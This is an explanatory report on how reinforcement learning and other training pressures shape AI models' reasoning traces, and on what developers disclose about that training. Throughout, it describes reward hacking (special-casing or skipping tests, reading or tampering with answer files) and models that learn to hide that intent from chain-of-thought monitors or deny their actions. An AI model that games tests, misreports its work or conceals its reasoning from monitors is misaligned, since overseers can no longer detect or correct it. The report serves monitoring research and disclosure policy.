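# Disclosing the Training Pressures Applied to AI Models' Reasoning

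## What is a reasoning trace, and how does training shape it?

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought (CoT), is the text that a language model writes while it works on a task, before or between its answers and actions. Developers and outside evaluators check traces for signs of misbehaviour, either by reading them themselves or by using a second model, and researchers call any such reader a monitor. How much a monitor can learn depends partly on training, because training that improves a model's performance on tasks also changes what it writes in its trace. Usually only the developer knows the details of that training. Some researchers therefore want developers to report the pressures that training put on the trace, others prefer measurements of how informative the trace still is, and some want both.

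Suppose a coding agent, a model that can read and edit files, is told to make every test in a software project pass, but one test keeps failing. The agent writes in its trace that the faulty function is hard to repair and that it will special-case the test, returning the expected value whenever that test's input arrives. It then makes this edit, and the test passes though the function is still broken. A reviewer might take a while to notice this from the edited code alone, but could learn it from one sentence of the trace. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reproduces a similar real case, in which the agent writes in its trace that it could add a function that skips all the tests, and does so in its next action. Such behaviour is called reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that the task's designers did not intend.

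*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a model might write such a thing down. Some tasks take more consecutive steps than the network can carry out internally, so the model has to use the trace as working memory for intermediate results. On easier tasks, the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning but tends to do so anyway. The announcement in the coding example probably falls into the second group, since a capable model could make the same edit without it. Such a sentence is useful to a monitor, but because the task doesn't require it, training could change or remove it without making the model worse at the task.

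### Two ways of training

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects example texts and adjusts the model's parameters to make those texts more probable. For a reasoning model, the examples can include whole traces written by people or by other models.

Reinforcement learning does not require examples for the model to copy. Instead, the model attempts a task, and a grader scores the attempt. One complete attempt, from the prompt through the trace to the final output, is called an episode. The score determines the reward, which is a single number. The training algorithm then makes attempts with high rewards more likely and attempts with low rewards less likely. A grader can be a short program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, a set of tests that runs the model's code, or another language model that scores a transcript.

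The Chinese developer DeepSeek used both methods and described the training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained a first model, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning and no supervised fine-tuning beforehand. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the successor, R1, DeepSeek began with supervised fine-tuning on thousands of traces in a more conversational style. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that some of these came from R1-Zero and that human annotators had filtered and corrected them. Reinforcement learning followed, then another round of fine-tuning on selected outputs, then more reinforcement learning.

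### Why a grader that never sees the trace still changes it

Write $x$ for the prompt, $c$ for the trace and $y$ for the final output. The model assigns a probability $\pi(c, y \mid x)$ to each possible pair of trace and output. Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters so as to raise the average reward $R$, and the standard expression for the direction of change, the policy gradient, is

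$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(c, y \mid x)\right]$$

The term $\nabla \log \pi(c, y \mid x)$ is the change in parameters that would make this attempt more probable. The factor in front sets the size and sign of that change. The baseline $b$ is roughly the reward the model usually gets on this prompt, so training makes an attempt more probable if its reward is above $b$ and less probable if it is below. Subtracting $b$ makes the estimate less noisy. It doesn't change the estimate's average as long as $b$ does not depend on the attempt, because the probabilities of all attempts sum to one.

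The model writes the trace first and the output afterwards, with the trace in view. The joint probability is therefore a product, $\pi(c \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, c)$, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi(c, y \mid x) = \log \pi(c \mid x) + \log \pi(y \mid x, c)$$

Now suppose that the grader sees only the output, so that the reward is $R(y)$. Putting the sum into the first expression gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R(y) - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(c \mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[(R(y) - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x, c)\right]$$

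The reward no longer depends on the trace, but the update still does, because the left-hand term multiplies the gradient for the tokens of $c$ (the words and word fragments a model writes) by a score that depends on $y$ alone. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same decomposition, without the baseline, for the ordinary case in which a program checks the final answer.

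DeepSeek sampled sixteen attempts per question and used their mean reward as the baseline. If four attempts at the coding task pass the tests and earn 1 while the other twelve earn 0, the baseline is 0.25. Each passing attempt then gets a weight of 0.75 and each failing one a weight of −0.25 (DeepSeek also divides by the standard deviation, which rescales all sixteen by the same factor). If one of the four passed by special-casing the test, its weight of 0.75 applies to every token of its trace, including the sentence that described the trick and any false starts before it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this as the main difficulty of training models to reason, because one final reward supervises many tokens without identifying which of them helped.

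Averaged over many attempts, however, training favours traces that tend to lead to well-scored outputs. If $Q(x, c)$ is the expected reward of the outputs that follow a given trace, the left-hand term equals $\mathbb{E}\left[(Q(x, c) - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(c \mid x)\right]$. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the process as a search for the traces most useful for reaching a high-reward answer. This gives some reason for optimism about monitoring, because a useful trace should contain material relevant to the answer.

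*BOW* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about likely next words, derives an exception. If the output does not depend on the trace, every trace has the same expected reward, so $Q$ is constant and the trace term averages to zero. The trace can then become what the paper calls "a decorative byproduct". It may still change, because single updates are noisy, and OpenAI lists drift from that noise among the ways reinforcement learning could make traces harder to monitor. The right-hand term also keeps changing parameters that the model uses for both the trace and the output.

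So "we put no pressure on the reasoning" is never literally true of a model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning. A developer can truthfully make the narrower claim that no training signal took the trace as input. In the notation above, this means every reward was a function of $x$ and $y$ alone. The developer's code and records can settle whether the claim is true, because they show which text went into which grader.

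Even the narrow claim needs care. DeepSeek says that R1-Zero's reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, with no constraints on the reasoning process, but it also describes an equally weighted reward for placing the reasoning between two designated tags. The tag reward is unlikely to worry anyone, but a precise claim would mention it. Supervised fine-tuning matters more. When the examples include traces, the model learns to reproduce them, so a developer who fine-tunes on traces could at most make the claim about its reinforcement learning. DeepSeek could not make even that claim for R1, because one reward depended on the language of the trace and a grader checked the reasoning for harmful content.

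### Direct and indirect pressure

Optimisation pressure is any feature of training that makes some kinds of trace more likely and others less likely. It is direct when it comes from a training signal that depends on the trace itself, and indirect when it changes the trace through a signal that does not. Published rewards often combine both kinds of signal. The table compares the reward that the French developer Mistral described in *Magistral* (2025) with DeepSeek's.

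| Model | Part of the reward | What the score depends on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 | Accuracy | The final answer, or whether the code passes its tests |
| | Format | The tags around the trace |
| | Language | The share of words in the trace that are in the target language |
| | Helpfulness | The final summary only |
| | Harmlessness | The trace and the final summary |
| Mistral's Magistral Medium | Format (0.1) | The tags around the trace and the layout of the answer |
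| | Correctness (0.9) | The answer |
| | Length (0 to −0.1) | The length of the whole completion, trace included |
| | Language (0.1) | Whether prompt, trace and answer are in the same language |

The harmlessness grader for R1 is the clearest example of direct pressure on reasoning. DeepSeek had it evaluate the reasoning process to catch harmful content, but limited the helpfulness grader to the summary to reduce interference with the reasoning. If the coding agent described earlier made two attempts with identical edits but mentioned the special-casing in only one trace, a grader that saw only the edits would have to score them equally. A grader that also read the traces might give the candid attempt a lower score, and the model could then recover the lost reward by dropping the mention and keeping the edit. Obfuscation means omitting or disguising the intent to misbehave in the trace while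 continuing to misbehave. Experiments are needed to determine how readily training produces it.

A grader is exposed to a reasoning trace if the trace is in its input, even if the trace doesn't change the score. Records of the grader's input show whether it was exposed. Finding out whether the trace affected the scores requires a comparison with a grader that wasn't given the trace.

Rewards for length, language or format are also direct pressures, though they don't depend on what the model is planning. Magistral's length penalty is zero until the completion comes near the maximum length, then falls linearly to −0.1. It is harder to say whether a token limit with no such penalty is a direct pressure. No grader measures length, but an attempt that runs out of tokens before it reaches an answer has no answer to score, and OpenAI counts limits on reasoning length among the incentives to reason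 less. Whether a reward for wording puts pressure on the reasoning depends on where it applies. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty that reduces the reward for a correct attempt as words like "wait" and "hmm" accumulate in the response, but thinking-mode responses on mathematics and reasoning tasks are exempt. An outsider who didn't know about the exemption would have thought the penalty put pressure on the reasoning in those tasks.

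Supervised training on chosen traces is direct because a person or a filter chose them. DeepSeek's annotators preferred readable reasoning, and the model learned from the traces they kept. A reader commenting on a review by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worried that such training could teach a model that its trace should look nice, even if the training traces came from a perfectly monitorable source.

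The first of the indirect pressures is spillover, a change in the trace that comes from rewarding or penalising only the final output. One route is the left-hand term of the derivation. If a line of reasoning tends to precede outputs that score badly, it becomes rarer. The other route is through shared parameters. If a grader marks down final reports that admit to a shortcut, the model learns to leave out the admission, and because the same network writes the trace, the admission may disappear from there too. Korbak and colleagues add two less direct routes. Human raters who see traces may be influenced by them when judging answers, and a grader trained on those judgements brings that influence into training even though it never reads a trace. Developers may also use traces to find and fix exploitable tasks. Over several training runs, the exploits that survive will tend to be those that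 traces did not reveal.

The other indirect pressure is inheritance. Developers often fine-tune a new model on an earlier model's outputs, and the new model may pick up habits that training gave the earlier one. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* raises the concern that a later model could acquire hard-to-monitor reasoning this way. Fine-tuning on an earlier model's traces is therefore a direct pressure on the new model's reasoning, and it can also pass on the effects of earlier pressures. A developer could truthfully say that no grader read the new model's traces, even if a grader had read the earlier model's traces during its training. Redwood Research thinks it very plausible that spillover and inheritance matter more to monitorability than a small amount of accidental grading.

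### What the pressures can damage

A trace's monitorability and faithfulness are easy to confuse. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect or predict properties of a model's behaviour from what it can read. It depends on the monitor as well as the model, since a stronger monitor may get more out of the same text. Faithfulness is how closely the trace matches the computation that produced the answer.

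A trace can be faithful or monitorable without being both. The coding agent's network may have settled on special-casing before the first word of the trace was written. In that case the stated deliberation didn't produce the edit, but a monitor can still learn from the trace exactly what to look for. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) makes the general point that a trace can supply useful evidence without faithfully explaining the answer. A trace may also reflect the computation accurately but fail to help a monitor that can't follow the technical argument. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) conclude that evidence for one property does not establish the other, and that anyone making a claim about traces should say which property they mean.

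Faithfulness is also harder to measure than monitorability, because nobody can observe the computation directly. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a behavioural measure. A predictor sees the model's answer and trace on one question, then guesses the model's answer to a slightly altered question. The measure is based on how much the trace improves the guess. Monitorability matters more directly for oversight, because a monitor needs to catch the special-cased test regardless of the order of events inside the network.

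### Reporting the training and publishing the traces

A developer can disclose how training treated a model's reasoning traces, including which graders had access to them and at which stages, without releasing the traces themselves. Releasing the traces does not replace this disclosure, because users may read every trace a model produces and learn nothing about the rewards that shaped them. A tidy, harmless-looking trace could come from a model with nothing to hide or from one whose grader penalised untidy thoughts.

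Publishing a trace can also mean releasing only a processed version, such as a provider's summary, which Li and colleagues distinguish from the raw trace. The processed version may leave out hesitation and self-correction, making the reasoning look more coherent than it was. OpenAI describes a separate summarising model as a way to show users acceptable text without strongly supervising the raw trace.

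Publishing raw traces can create pressure on them. Korbak and colleagues warn that a developer whose users see the reasoning has legal and reputational motives to train it to "look safe", so they decline to recommend for or against publication. The two published recipes give some support to a mild form of this worry, since both developers rewarded a property of the trace because people would read it. DeepSeek justified its language reward by readability and human preference, and Mistral introduced its own because mixed-language text, although coherent, was undesirable for users.

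## Which training pressures make reasoning harder to monitor?

The clearest evidence that training can make reasoning harder to monitor comes from cases where a grader penalises a model for writing about misbehaviour in its reasoning, but the misbehaviour is still rewarded. Penalties on the final output and some of the text a model learns from can have a similar effect. Findings on length penalties and on ordinary reinforcement learning conflict, partly because researchers have measured different things.

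### A monitor in the reward

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues were the first to show that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning trace can produce obfuscation.

The researchers first measured how much reading traces helps a monitor. OpenAI was training a frontier reasoning model on coding tasks, and the model had discovered two tricks that worked in nearly all of them. It could end the program before every test had run, or raise an exception that made the testing framework skip tests. Both tricks leave recognisable text in the code, so the researchers could count them with a simple search and check a monitor against the count. Their monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model, prompted to look for cheating. It caught 95% of the tricks when it read the trace along with the actions, and 60%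 when it read only the actions and outputs. About 77% of its alarms matched one of the two tricks when it read the trace, compared with 81% when it didn't. These last two figures understate its accuracy, because it was also looking for other kinds of cheating.

The experiment on training pressure used a non-frontier model and tasks deliberately left open to cheating. The agent could edit the tests, although its prompt told it not to. An attempt counted as cheating if the final code passed every test but failed at least one after the researchers restored the original tests. When the reward depended only on the tests, cheating rose steadily over training. A GPT-4o monitor that saw only the trace eventually caught almost all of it, because the agent was so open about its plans.

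The researchers then added the monitor's verdict to the reward. Under light optimisation, the agent became more capable and cheated no more than the agent trained without the extra term. With further training, it learned to write harmless-looking traces while still cheating at a significant rate. Outsiders who know that a grader read the traces also need to know the amount of training to tell which stage the model reached.

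OpenAI has since run experiments on its own accidental grading of traces, and Google has published a small result on direct pressure. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes it from the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon model. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, solution characteristics associated with reward hacking rose by 26% in relative terms, while the frequency of hacking-related words fell by 61%. The share of reward hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. In a comparable run after Google hid the traces, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which makes it less likely that mentions simply fade as a model gets more practice. Even at the end of the pressured run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks, so a monitor would have lost only part of its signal.

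### Penalties on the output alone

An obvious response is to hide reasoning traces from graders. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note from the MATS mentoring programme, tested whether that is enough by training Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to solve text puzzles. The reward combined a term for the correct answer with a penalty that depended only on the output.

In the simplest puzzle, the model learned which objects activated a detector and had to judge a new object. The penalty applied each time the word "detector" appeared in the output. The word also became rarer in the trace and disappeared in some runs.

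A second setting was closer to real misbehaviour. The model had a terminal and a file that stored the expected answer to a puzzle and checked the model's answer against it. The researchers had added a random number to the stored answer, so honest work always failed and the model could score only by reading the file or tampering with it. In one set of runs, they penalised the phrase "ground truth", which was the name of the variable that held the answer. The phrase almost vanished from the traces, and performance did not suffer. The researchers call this obfuscation, but they explain in the comments that the model typically wrote "answer" instead. A monitor that reads for meaning could probably still follow such a trace.

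The runs with a language model as judge are more troubling. GPT-4.1 mini read the model's explanations, with the terminal commands removed, and penalised the model if it was clearly reading the checking code. Early in training, the model said openly in its traces that it had read the code. Later, it attempted the puzzle again in its trace and did not mention the file. In most outputs, it claimed that it couldn't see the code, even though it opened the file in the same turn.

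With the penalty, the average pass rate was 82.6%, compared with 93.8% without it. One commenter took this drop as a sign that such rewards may not be competitive. Over 10,000 episodes, the judge's average penalty on the traces had fallen only from about 0.32 to 0.13. One of the researchers replied with a run of 40,000 episodes, in which that penalty fell to 0.05 and the pass rate was 87%. It was a single run, but it suggests that short experiments may underestimate spillover.

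The note attributes spillover to the two routes described earlier, the trace term of the policy gradient and the shared parameters. One of the researchers suggested a way to close the first. Write $g_c$ and $g_y$ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the trace and the output, and split the reward into a task term and a penalty. Leaving out the baseline, the ordinary update is

$$(R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{penalty}})(g_c + g_y)$$

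The suggested version drops only the product of the penalty and $g_c$:

$$R_{\text{task}}\,g_c + (R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{penalty}})\,g_y$$

The trace would then learn from success at the task and not from the penalty. Because the trace and the output share parameters, some of the penalty's effect would still reach the trace, so the researchers suggested combining this update with a separate model for each. They had already tried separate models with the ordinary update. That sometimes kept "detector" in the trace, but results varied a lot between runs, and training took about 30% longer in the terminal setting.

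Commenters gave good reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Some pointed out that the model trained on a single task, that the hack needed little or no reasoning, and that it was the only way to earn the reward. Another expected less spillover in models that distinguish more sharply between their trace and their answer, which a model of this size may hardly do. Later work suggests that the effect isn't limited to one task. A follow-up paper, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, appeared in November 2025, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Hadida and colleagues that obfuscation from output supervision can generalise to unseen tasks.

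A disclosure limited to which graders read the traces would miss any such loss.

### Length penalties and other routine incentives

Long traces cost more to generate, so developers have a commercial reason to shorten them. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with a length penalty that applied only when the answer was correct. A second model rated each trace from 0 to 4 on coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output) and on legibility (whether a person could follow it without help). The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings, so a trace needs high ratings on both to score well.

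| Questions | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The scores fell on all three sets, by between 2% and 8%. They measure how well a reader could reconstruct the solution to an exam question. They don't measure how many reward hacks a monitor would miss after the same training, and that effect could be worse or better.

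*Reasoning Under Pressure* (MacDermott and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent effect of common training incentives on monitorability after controlling for accuracy. The control matters because an incentive can change how often a model is right, and correct attempts may be easier for a monitor to interpret. Without it, a drop in ability could be mistaken for a drop in monitorability. I don't think the two results contradict each other, since a modest decline in rated completeness could easily not show up consistently on a different measure.

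Reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answer can make traces easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that monitorability improved early in such training, although nobody was aiming for this. These gains depended heavily on the training data, especially its diversity and whether it included instruction-following examples. Very hard tasks produced almost no gain compared with medium ones. The paper links the gains to less varied responses, as the model settles into a narrower set of reasoning patterns. Its definition of monitorability includes how faithfully the trace reflects the model's internal computation, so its scores are not interchangeable with a monitor's detection rate.

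The same paper found that allowing longer contexts during training may reduce the gain, even when performance improves. But OpenAI found longer reasoning easier to monitor. Length alone seems a poor guide to monitorability, so a developer who reports a length penalty would help outsiders more by also reporting how the penalty changed the reasoning traces.

### When the rewards conflict

Why does pressure on the trace do damage in some experiments and not in others? One team of researchers has proposed an answer that a developer can work out before training starts. It begins by splitting the reward into a term for the output and a term for the trace:

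$$R(c, y) = R_{\text{out}}(y) + R_{\text{trace}}(c)$$

The next step is to identify which behaviour earns a high output reward and what reasoning the model would naturally write before doing it. For the coding agent with a function that is hard to repair, the behaviour is special-casing the test, and the reasoning is the plan to do so. The last step is to determine how the trace term scores that reasoning.

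The trace and output terms of the reward conflict if the trace term penalises reasoning that the model needs for a good output. The model can then earn both rewards only by separating what it writes from what it does, and the framework predicts that monitorability will fall. The terms are orthogonal if the trace term has no bearing on the reasoning, as with a reward for placing it between two tags, and monitorability should then stay about the same. The terms are aligned if the text that scores well also helps the model reach a good output. For example, the task might be to say which way up a coin ends after many flips, with the trace term rewarding the model for writing down the coin's state after each one. Writing the correct states requires tracking the coin, which also gives the model the answer, so training should make the trace more informative.

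The team tested the framework on a coin-flip task and a task in which the model inserts backdoors into code. It used both reinforcement learning and an imitation of it, in which the model learns from rewards shown in its prompt. The classification predicted the measured changes in monitorability.

This explanation also fits the late stage of the experiment by Baker and colleagues, where the tests rewarded cheating and the monitor penalised talk of it, but not the early stage, when the same two terms produced a better agent. A conflict seems to indicate where training will tend to go if it continues, but not how soon. Length penalties fit loosely, since they conflict with the task to the extent that the model needs the tokens. In the experiments by Anwar and colleagues, scores fell more on graduate science and competition mathematics than on the broader question set.

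The framework covers spillover only if it is extended. In those experiments the trace term was zero, so there was nothing to classify. The extension would treat a penalty on the output as if part of it also applied to the trace. The penalty for talking about the checking code would then conflict with a task that requires reading that code.

Whether a trace grader makes reasoning harder to monitor depends on the rest of the reward and on the tasks. A penalty for scheming thoughts may teach the model to conceal them if cheating earns reward, but may have little effect if the tasks have no exploits. Outsiders can't tell from the description of DeepSeek's harmlessness grader for R1 whether it was likely to teach concealment, because they would need to know how often harmful reasoning helped the model earn its other rewards. A useful report would therefore include how exploitable the tasks were,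 or at least how often the developer found reward hacking in them.

### Training text, generated data and architecture

Training a model on documents about monitoring can also teach it to hide its reasoning. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels showed this in 2026 and extended the work to eight models. Anwar and colleagues reproduced one of their settings with GPT-OSS-120B as a customer-support agent. They first trained the model on synthetic documents that taught it to conceal product defects, then on documents that described a monitor reading its traces and a threat of shutdown if the monitor detected reasoning about concealment. The second set of documents included no examples of obfuscated reasoning, and the training applied no reward to the trace. The trained model denied the defect in 55.6% of conversations about defective products, and a monitor caught only 39.5% of these denials.

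The documents in this experiment were far more concentrated than anything in ordinary training data. Still, *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* raises the possibility that pretraining data now contains many descriptions of AI companies monitoring their models' traces. A record of graders and their inputs would not show any influence from these descriptions.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study of 10 November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI examined pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. They measured two proxies for monitorability rather than monitorability itself. The first is how well a model can solve problems without writing a trace, since a model that doesn't need the trace can also leave things out of it. The second is controllability, which is how well a model can alter its trace when instructed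 to.

The study found that models that predicted text better after pretraining (those with lower perplexity) also reasoned better without a trace. Some architectural changes also improved reasoning without a trace. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability, which is a model's control over its trace. The study calls both abilities imperfect proxies but concludes that traces will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. Inc. Russia, a business publication, reports that the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and that in separate tests the models with more control over their traces were no better at evading monitors. If so, controllability is better treated as a warning sign than as a measure of how well a model can hide its reasoning.

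The result on model-generated data gives some support to the worry that new models inherit hidden habits from older ones. It doesn't show that a model has inherited any particular habit. To show that, researchers would need to compare models trained on outputs from different sources.

Changes to a model's architecture can also make its reasoning harder to monitor, though they are not training pressures in the sense used here. *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, published by Understanding AI, describes a recent change at OpenAI that lets models compute for longer before they produce each token of the trace, so more of the reasoning can happen where no monitor can read it. According to *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, OpenAI reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but attributed this to neither architecture nor direct pressure on the trace. The November study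 doesn't necessarily contradict that, since some architectural changes may improve reasoning without a trace in general but not explain the difference between these two models.

### Does reinforcement learning raise or lower controllability?

The November finding on reinforcement learning seems to reverse one from eight months earlier. In March 2026 OpenAI published results from CoT-Control, a set of tests of whether models follow instructions about their reasoning traces, such as avoiding the word "chromosome" while reasoning about a genetics question. OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models, and none of the current frontier models complied in more than 15.4% of cases. Models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction and then broke it again.

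The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a higher maximum, 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's figure may exclude that model because it was no longer current. The same models followed comparable instructions about their final output between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time, so the difficulty was specific to the reasoning trace. Controllability was higher in larger open-weight models and lower on long traces and hard tasks. It fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer.

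Scores have since risen steeply. The table combines figures from OpenAI's system cards as reported by The Decoder and by Financial Express, in *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

| Model | Share of instructions followed | Length of trace | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.2% | 10,000 characters | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.3% | 10,000 characters | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 750 to 1,250 tokens | Financial Express |
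| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 750 to 1,250 tokens | Financial Express |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 750 to 1,250 tokens | Financial Express |

The first two rows are not strictly comparable with the others. 10,000 characters of English is usually about twice as many tokens as the shorter range, and longer traces are harder to control. The rise from 1.7% to 60.9% occurs at a single length, so length can't explain it.

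OpenAI's models are not the only ones that control their traces well. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any model current in October 2026, and that nobody noticed when it was released because the test did not yet exist.

The March and November findings can both be true. The March finding is about one kind of reinforcement learning, and the November finding is that reinforcement learning can raise controllability, not that it always does. Differences in the reward could plausibly explain the different results. A program that checks a mathematical answer does not reward the model for obeying instructions about style while it reasons, so the model may lose the habit of obeying them. Training that rewards a model for following detailed instructions might have the opposite effect if the habit extends to the reasoning trace.

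Trace length may also explain changes in the controllability score. Training that makes traces longer would lower the score, and shorter traces would raise it, even if the model's underlying control stayed the same. Anwar and colleagues had to correct for length when comparing controllability before and after their own training. The starting model could matter too, since a model already trained on model-generated data may begin with more control.

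These explanations are inferences, and neither finding tests them. Researchers could separate them by training the same starting model on different rewards and comparing traces of equal length. Until someone does, an outsider who knows only that a developer used reinforcement learning can't tell whether it is likely to have raised or lowered controllability. The developer would also need to disclose the kind of reward and the change in trace length.

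### Training traces to be more informative

If training can make traces less informative, it might also make them more so. Anwar and colleagues tried this with a reward for traces that help to predict the model's own output. For each prompt the model makes $n$ attempts, and attempt $i$ has trace $c_i$ and output $y_i$. Its reward is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\left[\log \pi(y_i \mid x, c_i) - \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(y_i \mid x, c_k)\right)\right]$$

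The first term measures the output's probability after its own trace. The second measures its average probability across all the traces for that prompt, and the factor in front adjusts for the output's length. If the coding agent would special-case the test with the same probability whatever it had written in its trace, the two terms are equal and the reward is zero. If special-casing is likely only after the one trace in sixteen where the agent states that plan, the difference approaches $\log 16$, or about 2.8. On average, the reward estimates the mutual information between trace and output given the prompt, which is how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output.

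This training uses no monitor and doesn't require anyone to label misbehaviour in advance. However, the model could cheat by developing a private code in which a harmless phrase means that it is about to special-case the test. To discourage this, the researchers penalised changes in the probability of each output given its trace, relative to the original model. This makes it hard for a phrase that did not lead to special-casing before to start doing so. They also capped the reward for traces that were already informative, so that training concentrated on the least informative ones.

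The method was tested on three models with damaged reasoning traces. Two had learned to conceal misbehaviour, and the third, GPT-OSS-120B, had been trained with a length penalty. For GPT-OSS-120B, the method recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability on the science questions while keeping 80.2% of the token savings. Recovery was weaker on datasets not used in training, at 42.4% for MMLU-Pro and 23.6% for AIME.

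| Model and source of the damage | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training against a monitor | Attempts that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| | Attempts that solve the task properly | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| | Cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| | False alarms | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, documents about monitoring | Denials of a defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
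| | Denials that the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The monitor still missed most of the coding model's remaining cheating, but the model now cheated much less often, so undetected cheating fell from about 85% to about 17% of all attempts. The researchers distinguish revelation, where the model behaves as before but its trace now exposes the behaviour, from replacement, where both its reasoning and its behaviour change. They found mainly replacement in the coding model. This is welcome, but it makes the experiment weaker evidence that the method exposes misbehaviour that persists.

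The method also helped with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model whose traces had not been damaged. On three benchmarks of harmful requests, monitors became better at predicting from partial traces whether the model would give an unsafe response. Their balanced accuracy, which weights safe and unsafe cases equally, rose by between 3 and 11 percentage points. In another test, on ethical judgements, traces roughly doubled in length, so the method may use up some of the compute that length penalties are meant to save.

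Directly rewarding a model when a monitor succeeds has had more mixed results. *Learning to Be Monitored* tested this alongside two forms of training on the model's own selected outputs. All three generally improved measured monitorability, though the paper's two scores sometimes conflicted on individual tasks. MacDermott and colleagues found limited and inconsistent gains. Anwar and colleagues suggest that a simple right-or-wrong signal may give the model too little guidance about how to change its reasoning trace.

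All of these methods are direct pressures. If asked whether training acted on the reasoning, a developer who used one would have to answer yes, as would a developer who penalised candid traces. The answer is useful only if the developer also discloses what the signal rewarded.

### How far the small experiments carry over

Most of the experiments that applied a known pressure used small models, short runs or tasks with a built-in exploit, which probably exaggerates some effects. In ordinary training, a model can often earn its reward by doing the task as intended, and many different tasks influence its traces in competing ways. Anwar and colleagues say that their gains may not extend to naturally occurring failures in stronger models or persist through later training.

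Other differences could make the harm greater in frontier models. Their training lasts much longer, and concealment increased with training in both OpenAI's monitor experiment and the longer spillover run. They also have more control over their traces than models had a year earlier. The experiments are therefore decent evidence of which pressures can do harm, but poor evidence of how much harm a given amount of pressure does in a production model.

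On that evidence, it is most important to report any grader that could see traces, what it rewarded, how much training it influenced and whether the tasks allowed cheating. Penalties for admissions or suspicious explanations in outputs are nearly as important, because developers could easily leave them out of an account of pressure on reasoning. Length penalties are also worth reporting, along with the change in trace length, as is the origin of training text, particularly outputs from earlier models and documents about monitoring. The case for reporting tag formats is much weaker, since none of these experiments suggests that the formats hide anything.

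## What do developers say about training on reasoning?

OpenAI says that it aims to avoid showing reasoning traces to graders during reinforcement learning, and that it is fairly confident no significant grading of traces affected GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026. These claims are about graders, so they don't cover supervised fine-tuning on traces or spillover from penalties on the output. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tend to describe more of their training, but several don't say whether their graders see the traces.

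### OpenAI's policy before Astra

OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card*, ChatGPT showed users a summary of the model's reasoning trace. Showing a summary gave OpenAI less reason to make the raw trace presentable, but it was not a claim that training had not affected the trace.

OpenAI deliberately trained the reasoning of its early models. Its method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason about OpenAI's safety policies before it answers a risky request. OpenAI mentions the method in the system card for o3 and o4-mini. One part of the method, process supervision, puts direct pressure on the reasoning trace by training the model on it. The other part is reinforcement learning on outcomes, which OpenAI found refined the safety reasoning the model had already learned.

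Such training could help or hinder a monitor. A model that has learned to discuss a policy may state which rule it is about to break, or it may recite the rule regardless of what it does next. A ban on grading traces would not rule out this recitation, because the model can learn the habit from example traces without any grader.

In March 2025 OpenAI published an experiment in which an agent learned to hide its cheating from a monitor, and advised the whole industry not to apply strong optimisation pressure directly to the traces of frontier reasoning models. The advice did not rule out light pressure, which had produced a more capable agent in the experiment. OpenAI still urged extreme caution, because in practice a developer would find it hard to tell when a model had begun to hide its intent. The recommendation was provisional, since OpenAI hoped that researchers would find ways to optimise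 traces without this drawback.

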